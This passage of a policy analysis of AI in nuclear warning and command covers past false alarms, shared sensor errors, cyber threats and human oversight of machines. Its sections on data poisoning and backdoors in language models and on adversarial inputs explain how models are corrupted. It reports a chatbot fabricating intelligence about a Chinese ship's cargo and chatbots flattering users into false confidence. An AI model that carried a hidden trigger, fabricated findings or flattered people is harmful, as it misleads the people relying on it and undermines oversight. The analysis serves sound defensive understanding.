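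AI might have recognised such an odd pattern slightly sooner than the officers did. But after the June 3 alarm, engineers installed a program to catch this error, and it did not stop the June 6 alarm. The lasting fixes were simple. NORAD's computers began comparing each outgoing message with its source data, and NORAD stopped using the attack format to test its lines. Its crews also got a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving. Better classification of sensor data would have made no difference, because even a perfect assessment would have passed through the faulty chip.

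The two American alarms suggest a danger in sensor fusion. In both cases, officers could compare NORAD's processed results with data that had not gone through the same machine. An AI system that replaced separate displays with a combined picture could remove the evidence that exposed the errors.

### A scientific rocket, 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like an American Trident missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Russian President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden estimates in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes.

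It is less clear what exposed this error. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and the radars could establish this by tracking it for longer. Forden infers that Yeltsin's display also showed no attack from the United States, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock. This inference is plausible, but it is based on the satellites' coverage rather than a record of what Yeltsin saw.

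AI could have helped more here than in the American alarms, because the Russians had detected a real object and had to work out what it was. Software might have found differences between this rocket's flight and a Trident's. However, the rocket was the largest of its kind ever launched from Andøya, so there were few similar flights to use as training data. A model trained on many Trident flights and none by such a rocket might also have misidentified it as a Trident.

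Forden mentions that someone had issued a notice before the launch, but the radar crews evidently did not connect it with the object on their screens. Conventional software might have been enough to solve this problem without AI, since it could match launch notices to radar tracks, provided that the notices reached it.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

Crews usually trust a warning more when a second sensor confirms it. An example with invented rates shows how much the value of that confirmation depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and each of two sensors detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

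Over 100 million days, about 274,000 years, there would be 100 attacks. One sensor would detect 99 of them and give 10,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, an alarm from that sensor alone would have only a 1% chance of being real, even though the sensor is quite accurate.

If the two sensors' errors are independent, both would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would therefore have a 99% chance of being real.

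But suppose 1% of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that affects both sensors, such as an error in a shared processing centre. That adds 100 false double alarms, slightly more than the number of real ones, so the chance that a double alarm is real drops to 49%.

Next, suppose AI cuts each sensor's false alarms by 90%, to 1,000, but both sensors use the same AI software, which causes 10% of those false alarms to occur in both at once. The sensors then share 100 false alarms. A double alarm still has only a 49% chance of being real, so improving each sensor has not made the confirmation any more trustworthy.

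| System | False alarms from each sensor | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software, independent errors | 10,000 | 1 | 99% |
| Existing software, 1% of errors shared | 10,000 | 101 | 49% |
| AI, 10% of errors shared | 1,000 | 100 | 49% |
| AI, 1% of errors shared | 1,000 | 10 | 91% |

Independence between the sensors can therefore matter more than the accuracy of either one. AI would still help somewhat in this example, because crews would get far fewer false alarms, and an alarm from one sensor would have a 9% chance of being real instead of 1%. If engineers could also keep the shared portion at 1%, AI would be a clear improvement. There seems to be no public estimate of how often shared software would make satellites and radars fail together, so nobody outside the military can say which row is closest to reality.

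The results also depend on the chance of an attack. If a crisis raised it to one in 10,000 a day, an alarm from one sensor with the existing software would have about a 50% chance of being real. Officers are right to take the political situation into account, but they have to guess how much it has raised the risk. The National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, who argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if tensions had been high.

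### Separate models and separate processing

Designers can respond by keeping the systems apart. One team could build a model for the satellite data and another could build one for the radar data, using different training examples and computers. Neither model would receive the other's output, and a simple rule would compare the two results at the end.

Brown did something similar after the 1980 alarms, when NORAD switched to a backup computer with "completely different hardware and software", according to the Department of Defense report. However, the backup lacked some of the displays NORAD used for detailed assessment. Saltini similarly thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks where other systems can take over if it fails.

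Separate models may be less independent than they seem. If both teams train on simulations that rest on the same intelligence about an enemy's missiles, an error in that intelligence will affect both models. The models also need to be independent in less obvious ways, such as their power supply. GAO found in 1981 that NORAD's main computers still needed an uninterruptible power supply. GAO's later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that NORAD would not get one until November 1985. NORAD had added redundant systems by the time of the testimony, but false events were still occurring.

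The need for independent confirmation also limits what sensor fusion can achieve. Much of fusion's benefit comes from having one program analyze all the data together, since a faint infrared signal and a faint radar echo may be convincing only in combination. A combined model can find such objects, but it cannot independently confirm its own results. Engineers could run it alongside the separate systems and use it to show crews where to look.

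In the example, false double alarms occur about once every 2,700 years, so engineers could not measure the risk of a shared error by waiting for one. They would have to study minor errors instead, by giving both models data from the same events and counting how often both misjudge the same event. This would reveal weaknesses the models share in ordinary conditions, but might miss one that appears only in a large attack.

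### Missing a real attack

Machine-learning software faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed launches as any other detector. In the scoring example, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 would reduce the share of missed missiles from 2.3% to 0.1%, but let through more than 40 times as many false tracks. A better model can reduce both errors by separating missiles from false tracks more clearly, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

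The same choice arises with two sensors. If commanders act only when both give an alarm, they will miss about 2% of attacks in the earlier example. If they act on either alarm and the sensors' misses are independent, they will miss one attack in 10,000 but face about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. Shared software would weaken this protection too. If 10% of misses affected both sensors, commanders would miss about 11 attacks in 10,000 instead of one.

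Repeated false alarms can also make people slower to believe a real one. In June 1980 Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come just before it, since the officers on June 3 were confused even after they recognised the error. AI that removed most false tracks would give crews fewer reasons to dismiss an alarm.

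How a country weighs missed attacks against false alarms depends partly on whether its nuclear forces could survive an attack. The United States can more safely wait for confirmation because of its submarines, whose missiles carried 1,050 warheads by Wright's count in 2015. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, because they fear that a surprise strike could destroy much of their arsenal. A country in that position has more reason to set its software to report doubtful signals, which would produce more false alarms.

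## Would AI make these systems safer from cyber attack or easier to attack?

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, but someone with access to the right computer could deliberately put false missiles on a screen or hide real ones. AI can help defenders find flaws in software and notice intruders, and much of that work can take place outside the warning system. A machine-learning model inside the warning system would give attackers new targets, including the data that trains it and the company that supplies it.

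### What an attacker could do

The simplest cyber attack is an intrusion, in which someone gets into a computer or network without permission. The intruder may only want to read messages or learn how a warning centre works, but could later use the same access to crash the centre's computers or block its communication lines. Crews would notice that data had stopped arriving, but corrupted data is harder to spot because the screens keep working and show false information.

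An attacker who cannot break into a system may instead hide a weakness in a supplier's hardware or software, which the military then installs.

Correll puts cyber at the top of his list of threats, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Top of "Threat Vector" List For STRATCOM Commander*. Rudd (2026), who heads the US Cyber Command that defends the warning systems, told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that state-backed hackers were probing American weapons systems and military networks. Sutton (2026) says in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* that Chinese groups have also placed disruptive tools in American infrastructure for possible use in a war, and have persisted there even after defenders found them. Neither official described a breach of the nuclear warning system, but warning centres need electricity and telephone lines, so an attack on civilian infrastructure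 could affect them without touching a military computer.

Attackers can also target people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). One concern was that an enemy could use AI and commercial data to identify the people who run nuclear forces, then deceive or blackmail them. A single exchange between a smartphone and a cell tower can involve up to 200 data fields, some of which end up with data brokers.

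### What official tests have found

The most detailed public account of military cybersecurity is still GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development. Nearly all the major programmes had flaws that could stop the weapons from doing their jobs. Two testers got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined attacker can spend months on a target.

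In one test, the testers could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. Another team worked undetected for several weeks. Some systems detected the testers, but this didn't always help. One intrusion alarm was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted another system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal.

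GAO did not name the weapons, and the military may have fixed some of the flaws before using the weapons. But in one programme, engineers had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test. The Center for Public Integrity's *The military's weapons are vulnerable to hacking* reports that Navy testers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a communications satellite network, and that half of these vulnerabilities had a high potential to let an intruder in.

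Newer results are somewhat better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent testing office, judged whether 12 systems could survive attack. Six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. In the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems passed. The improvement could be luck, because even if the true pass rate had stayed at 30%, a group of 12 would include six or more passes about 12% of the time.

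DOT&E also assessed the cybersecurity of NC3 in 2025 but did not publish the results. Its teams carried out nine physical security assessments that year, including one for STRATCOM, to see whether someone who got into a building could get into its networks. They found serious weaknesses at several unnamed facilities.

Other official work on nuclear command is just as hard to see. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) is entirely classified. In January, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit of how well the Pentagon reduces cyber risks in its high-risk NC3 systems. Outsiders therefore have to judge nuclear command mostly from tests of other weapons, and cannot tell whether the extra care nuclear systems receive has made them much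 safer.

### The protection that old equipment gave

Until 2019, a system that carried messages to American nuclear forces used a 1970s computer and eight-inch floppy disks. A remote hacker can do little to a computer with no connection to an outside network. The warheads also benefit from their age. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that officials at the agency that maintains them said current weapons contain little information technology at risk, though designs due after 2030 may contain more.

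This protection was never complete. Someone with physical access, or a supplier, could still tamper with an isolated machine. GAO described one weapon that kept out remote attackers but not insiders. Officials told GAO that their weapons were safer because they typically had no direct connection to the internet, but GAO pointed out that radio and radar receivers could also let an attacker in.

Networked replacements can encrypt their messages, and engineers can repair their software more easily. But each connection also gives an intruder another possible route, and a well-protected new system can become vulnerable when engineers connect it to a poorly protected old one. The Pentagon's answer is zero trust, in which a network checks every request, even from users and machines already inside it. The Pentagon aims to apply this to weapons systems by 2035, according to Breaking Defense (2025).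 Much of the new warning equipment should be in use years before then.

AI adds to the pressure to connect systems. Cotton wanted agencies to share data so that AI could use it, and a tool like Pathfinder is useful because it draws on hundreds of sensors. Even if the model were secure, the links that supply its data could help an intruder move from one system to another. Engineers can reduce this risk with one-way links, which carry data to the model but nothing back. These links would protect the sensors from an intruder in the AI system, but they would not stop false sensor data from reaching the model.

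### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that language models found under 20% of the real vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations search important software with its Mythos model. It also searches open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use, and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

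Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work:

| Stage | Number by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the original software | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck judged the same project more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the count for Infosecurity Magazine. VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic,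 about 0.5% of the year's total, and identified attacks using only two of them.

Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, using Anthropic's total of 629. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6%, which is unfair to the maintainers because they have not been told about most of the possible flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism and rejects part. It notes that outsiders cannot count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

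Some of those companies are moving quickly. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. A company with paid engineers and control of its own code can use AI to fix more flaws, but a volunteer with a backlog of reports may not be able to, especially if many of the reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck.

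Nuclear command systems are probably patched relatively slowly. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months. The delay is sensible, since a bad patch in a warning system could cause the failure it was meant to prevent. Some equipment can be updated only when it returns to a particular base.

Fixing a few flaws may also do little good. If a system has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one this year, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 12 of them lowers that chance only to 59%, while fixing 90 lowers it to 10%. Finding flaws with AI therefore helps most when the owner can repair nearly all of them. Otherwise the owner has a long list of unfixed flaws that would be very valuable to a spy.

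Defenders have one advantage in that they can search their own source code and designs, which an attacker may not have. But GAO notes that many weapons use commercial and open-source software, which an enemy can search with AI just as easily. Sutton told Congress that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI in their operations.

### Spotting intruders

AI can also watch a network for unusual activity. A program learns what normal traffic looks like and alerts staff when traffic differs, such as when a computer starts sending large files at night. This can reveal an attack that nobody has seen before, whereas older software mostly looks for known patterns. Cyber Command is investing in machine learning to detect threats and respond faster. Rudd reports early success from pilot projects but gives no figures.

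False alerts could again limit the benefit. If a network records 10 million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff receive 100 false alerts a day. With one real intrusion a month, that is about 3,000 false alerts for each real intrusion. A model with a tenth of the error rate would still produce about 300 for each one. Staff could easily start ignoring the alerts, like the operators whose alarm was always red.

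Warning networks should be easier to monitor than office networks because their computers exchange a limited range of messages in fixed formats. Engineers can list the permitted messages and block everything else without a learned model. A model would be more useful for catching an intruder who sends permitted messages in an odd order or at odd times. But traffic also changes in a crisis, when many more people join conferences and request data. A model trained on peacetime traffic might wrongly flag this as an attack, and if it were allowed to disconnect computers, it could cut off a warning centre during the crisis.

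During STRATCOM's Global Thunder 2025 exercise, DOT&E assessors measured improvements in cyber defence, especially in combining data from monitoring tools on several NC3 networks. DOT&E's report does not attribute these improvements to AI. Better connections between ordinary monitoring tools may have been enough to produce them.

### Getting messages through after an attack

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could help launch orders reach nuclear forces over damaged communications. If a satellite link failed, for example, software could find another route. Civilian networks have done this with conventional routing programs for decades. Machine learning might improve on those programs by predicting which links are about to fail, but a network under nuclear attack would look nothing like the one the system was trained on.

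Launch orders also need clever routing less than other messages do, because they are short enough to send over several routes at once. If four independent routes each have a 30% chance of working after an attack, and the command centre sends a 150-character order over all four, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 76%. If the order instead depends on an AI program that always picks a working route when there is one, and an attacker has a 20% chance of disabling that program, the order's chance of arriving falls to 61%.

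Rerouting matters more for data from warning satellites, because there may be too much of it to send by every route. Software would have to choose which data goes first. That is a reasonable job for automation, provided crews can still get some data if the software fails.

### Corrupting what a model learns

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. The crudest version makes the model worse at everything, which testers would probably notice. A more dangerous version creates a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until it receives a particular signal. A test on 100,000 ordinary tracks would not reveal a backdoor if none of the tracks contained the signal.

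A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to compromise a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

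This result applies most directly to language models used in strategic warning, because they learn from public text and anyone can publish a web page. Models for infrared or radar data would learn from the military's own recordings and simulations, so an attacker would usually need access to a military network or a contractor to tamper with the data. The experiment does not show how many false tracks it would take to create a backdoor in a missile classifier.

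A foreign government could also influence the training data without hacking, through its own missile tests. It could fly a new glider in an unusual way whenever it expected American satellites to be watching. If the United States had recorded only 20 flights and five were staged, a quarter of the examples would be misleading. Human analysts could fall for the same trick, but they might ask why the flights looked odd.

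### Fooling a trained model

An attacker may also leave the training data alone and design an input that causes the finished model to produce a wrong output. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this weakness was common to neural networks and had no known solution. Training a model on examples of such inputs reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

A simplified detector shows why the weakness exists. It takes an image of 10,000 pixels, adds some of the pixel values and subtracts the others, and reports a missile if the total is high enough. Random noise changes each pixel by about 0.01. These changes mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows which pixels the detector adds and which it subtracts can change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total. None of these changes cancel out, so the total rises by 100, even though a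 person looking at the image would see only a little noise.

Most such experiments let the attacker edit the whole image. An enemy outside the system could not do this to a warning satellite. A distant rocket plume probably covers only a few pixels. To move the detector's total by 100 with four pixels, the attacker would have to change each by 25, which is 2,500 times the normal noise and easy for software to flag. An intruder who had reached the computers behind the sensor could edit every pixel, but could also simply insert a picture of a missile, which would fool rule-based software too.

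Some research involves infrared sensors in realistic conditions. DOT&E describes a three-year American project on protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. Aircraft can confuse these missiles by shining a laser at them in a coded pattern, and experts had spent years developing codes for particular missiles. Optimisation software took days to produce codes that worked against several missiles and defeated the targeted ones more reliably, in the laboratory and in simulations. In simulations, the project also used machine learning to identify incoming missiles faster and more accurately than existing software.

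The project suggests that software can design infrared signals that fool a sensor even if the software has no access to the sensor's computer. But a missile's seeker is close to the aircraft and follows one target, while a warning satellite is thousands of miles away and can compare its data with that of other satellites. The laser codes also work on missiles that use no machine learning. Deception is an old problem for sensors, and a learned model mainly adds errors that are harder for its designers to foresee.

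Radar may be easier to deceive from a distance, because an enemy can transmit signals straight into the receiver. To fake a convincing attack, the enemy would still have to fool the infrared satellites at the same time. If both sensors relied on the same model, one well-designed deception might work on both, deliberately causing a common-cause failure.

### Suppliers and vendors

Sutton told Congress that AI models are open to compromise "at every point in their supply chains", from the first training data to the finished product. Conventional programs have supply chains too, but engineers can read their code, whereas nobody can tell from reading the billions of numbers in a large model whether a supplier has added a backdoor.

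The Pentagon has struggled to secure even conventional supply chains. DOT&E has repeatedly asked the Air Force to test the security of the supply chain for new software in its air operations centres, which plan and direct air missions, but the Air Force did not do so in fiscal 2025. GAO also found little assurance that subcontractors for American nuclear weapons were protecting sensitive information.

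The software that connects AI to other systems can have flaws too. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of them in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced so that AI assistants could use other software. Suppliers had fixed the five that the researchers made public, but many others were still unfixed in late November. There is no public evidence that nuclear command uses this software. The flaws matter more for AI agents in ordinary military offices, whose work might later reach nuclear planners.

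Depending on one company is also risky, even if nobody tampers with the model, because the company might change the model in an update, restrict its use or go out of business. This became a legal issue in 2026, after Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

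The ruling did not establish that Anthropic had tampered with anything, and in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. But the government's reasoning would apply to any vendor that keeps control of its model, even one whose policies the Pentagon likes.

The military could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, which would stop the vendor from changing it remotely. The copy would still contain any backdoor introduced during training, and it would become outdated as enemies introduced new missiles. Each update would need the same checks as the original. Buying from two vendors would reduce dependence on either, though both might have used some of the same data or open-source software.

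### When spying looks like preparation for war

A cyber intrusion can be dangerous even if it damages nothing. Kimball's worry about networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces applies to the American warning satellites. China might hack the satellites' ground station during a conventional war just to weaken American missile defences, but an enemy planning a nuclear strike would want to do the same.

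The code an intruder leaves in a computer may not show whether the aim is spying or sabotage. Both require much the same access, and an intruder can switch from spying to sabotage within minutes. If the intrusion disables a satellite feed, crews can no longer use that feed to confirm that no missiles are coming.

Officers who find an intrusion could easily overestimate the chance of a nuclear strike. Suppose an enemy preparing a strike would leave a detectable intrusion in 90% of months, and ordinary peacetime spying leaves one in 10% of months. Finding an intrusion in peacetime then makes the odds of a strike nine times higher. In a conventional war, however, intrusions might turn up in 60% of months with no nuclear strike planned, so finding one should raise the odds only by half. If the chance of a strike was 0.1% beforehand, it should rise to 0.15%. Officers who forgot that the enemy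 might be intruding to help fight the conventional war would put it at 0.9%, six times the correct figure.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Colby called sufficient in 2026, included attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. This threat may deter some attacks, but it also makes misunderstanding one more dangerous.

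AI could make misreadings of cyber intrusions more or less likely. It could help investigators search old records and establish that an intruder had been in a system for years, which would point to routine spying. But staff who ran a powerful new search during a crisis might find several old intrusions and mistake them for new ones. Regular searches in peacetime would reduce this risk.

### Where AI helps the defence

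The strongest uses of AI against cyber attack do not require a learned model in the warning chain. Engineers in a laboratory can use AI to search a copy of the warning software for flaws, then fix and test the software before installing it. AI monitoring software can receive copies of network traffic through a one-way link and alert people without being able to block anything. If either tool failed, the warning system would keep working as before.

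AI is much less help with slow repairs, careless passwords or unvetted suppliers. A model that classifies missile tracks would do nothing to keep intruders out, and would itself need protection from poisoned data, deceptive inputs and tampering in its supply chain. The threat of cyber attack is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to use AI to protect nuclear command software, but a poor one for using it to interpret warnings or advise on a response.

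## Will people catch the machine's mistakes?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command usually promise to keep a human in the loop, which means the machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. This makes the system safer only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Shaw and colleagues describe a concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Evidence on how well people check machines is mixed, and comes from a few famous incidents and a growing number of experiments.

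### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. A red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile from a base in the United States, then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as the highest possible. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high cloud.

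Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He was trained to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He was an engineer and knew the satellite system was new and had problems. Colleagues watching the satellite's optical picture saw no rocket plumes. The ground radars showed nothing either, though real missiles would not yet have come over their horizon. Petrov later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty.

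The alarm showed only five missiles, which was a strong clue that it was false. Suppose the alarm was equally likely to be real or false, that half of all false alarms would show so few missiles, and that only 1% of real attacks would. Seeing five missiles then raises the chance of a false alarm from 50% to 98%. But this depends on knowing how the enemy would attack. If 20% of real attacks began with a handful of missiles, perhaps to destroy a command centre, the chance of a false alarm would be only 71%.

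Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation. It is therefore hard to know what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Most of the public account also comes from interviews he gave years later. In them, he suggested that a colleague with a purely military education might have passed the warning on.

One success is weak evidence about officers in general. If only half of them would have done the same, there was still a 50% chance that the officer on duty that night would. People also caught the errors behind the alarms of November 1979, June 3 and June 6, 1980, and January 1995 in time, which makes five. Officers who caught only 55% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. There is also a selection effect, since a failure might have left few people alive to record it.

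Petrov's case shows that a person can use knowledge that nobody has put into the machine. Horowitz and colleagues similarly call automation "brittle" because it can't react to the wider context as flexibly as people can. But Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new and had a poor reputation. An officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to question it.

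### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the largest military experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of the wings and tail to tell them apart. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received a recommendation from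 what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some rounds had no recommendation.

People changed their answers 23% of the time when they had the chance. Their knowledge of AI made a modest difference. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Less skilled people switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

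These figures include switches to correct answers, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, which is as accurate as a coin toss between two answers, though participants did not know this. A real warning system would be right far more often, which may make people less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

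*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
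| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second row is the best guide to how often wrong advice misled people, because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. The cadets did fairly well even when the advice was wrong, but in these rounds they could see all the features they needed and had given their own answer before the AI advised them. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

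The third row probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But their analysis includes 516 rounds, and the 236 cadets would have received AI advice in only about 524 (five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four out of nine). The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it.

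A study of Israeli military personnel offers better evidence that soldiers can trust a machine too little. Researchers built a realistic copy of an AI system for choosing military targets and tested it on 2,015 personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. If people become more sceptical as the stakes rise, officers might be less likely to believe a false missile warning, but also slower to believe a real one.

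People did much worse with hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions, 76 of which an AI model got wrong. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Even when they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

If a warning crew behaved the same way with software that was right in 95 cases out of 100, it would catch about two of the five errors but reject about 22 of the 95 correct results. Trained officers working on a familiar problem should do better. But the gap between the two experiments suggests that people catch far more mistakes when they can work out the answer themselves, as the cadets could. Checking a summary of thousands of intelligence reports is more like answering the hard questions.

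Chatbots may create further problems. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school that found people spend less and less time checking language models' results and sometimes rely on an answer they know is wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Such agreement could mislead an officer who already suspects an attack.

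Few studies involve people as senior as those who would advise a president. One exception is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Surveys like this measure attitudes, and officers who say they would question a machine may not do so in a real crisis.

### Friendly fire from Patriot batteries

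Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers track and classify aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, the software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado. On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

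Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews were supposed to catch errors, but they had little time and no good second source of information to check the screen's labels against. The officers who recognized NORAD's 1979 attack warning as false did have a second source.

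Crews can also make a fatal mistake by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling officers to be more sceptical of computers would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

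### A Chinese ship's cargo, 2026

Language models add another kind of error because they can invent things. A model generates text piece by piece to fit the request and the text so far. It may be able to consult documents, but it can generate a plausible sentence without checking that it is true. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a citation that credits a real author with an article that does not exist. Such an error is hard to spot because the false parts are as well written as the true ones.

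An invention of this kind apparently came close to causing a confrontation with China in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026) gives a clear summary of their account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*:

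1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst did not catch the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
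4. The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. With aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

The error entered at the second step, and the analyst was the first person who could have caught it. The third step made the error harder for anyone else to catch, because the report then looked like ordinary intelligence work. Readers may have assumed an analyst had reached the conclusion by studying the evidence, and commanders had no obvious reason to treat the report differently from any other.

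People did catch the mistake, which supports keeping them in the loop. But they caught it late, after several others had missed it. They also had time to go back to the sources because organising a boarding takes a while, whereas a president responding to a missile warning would have only minutes.

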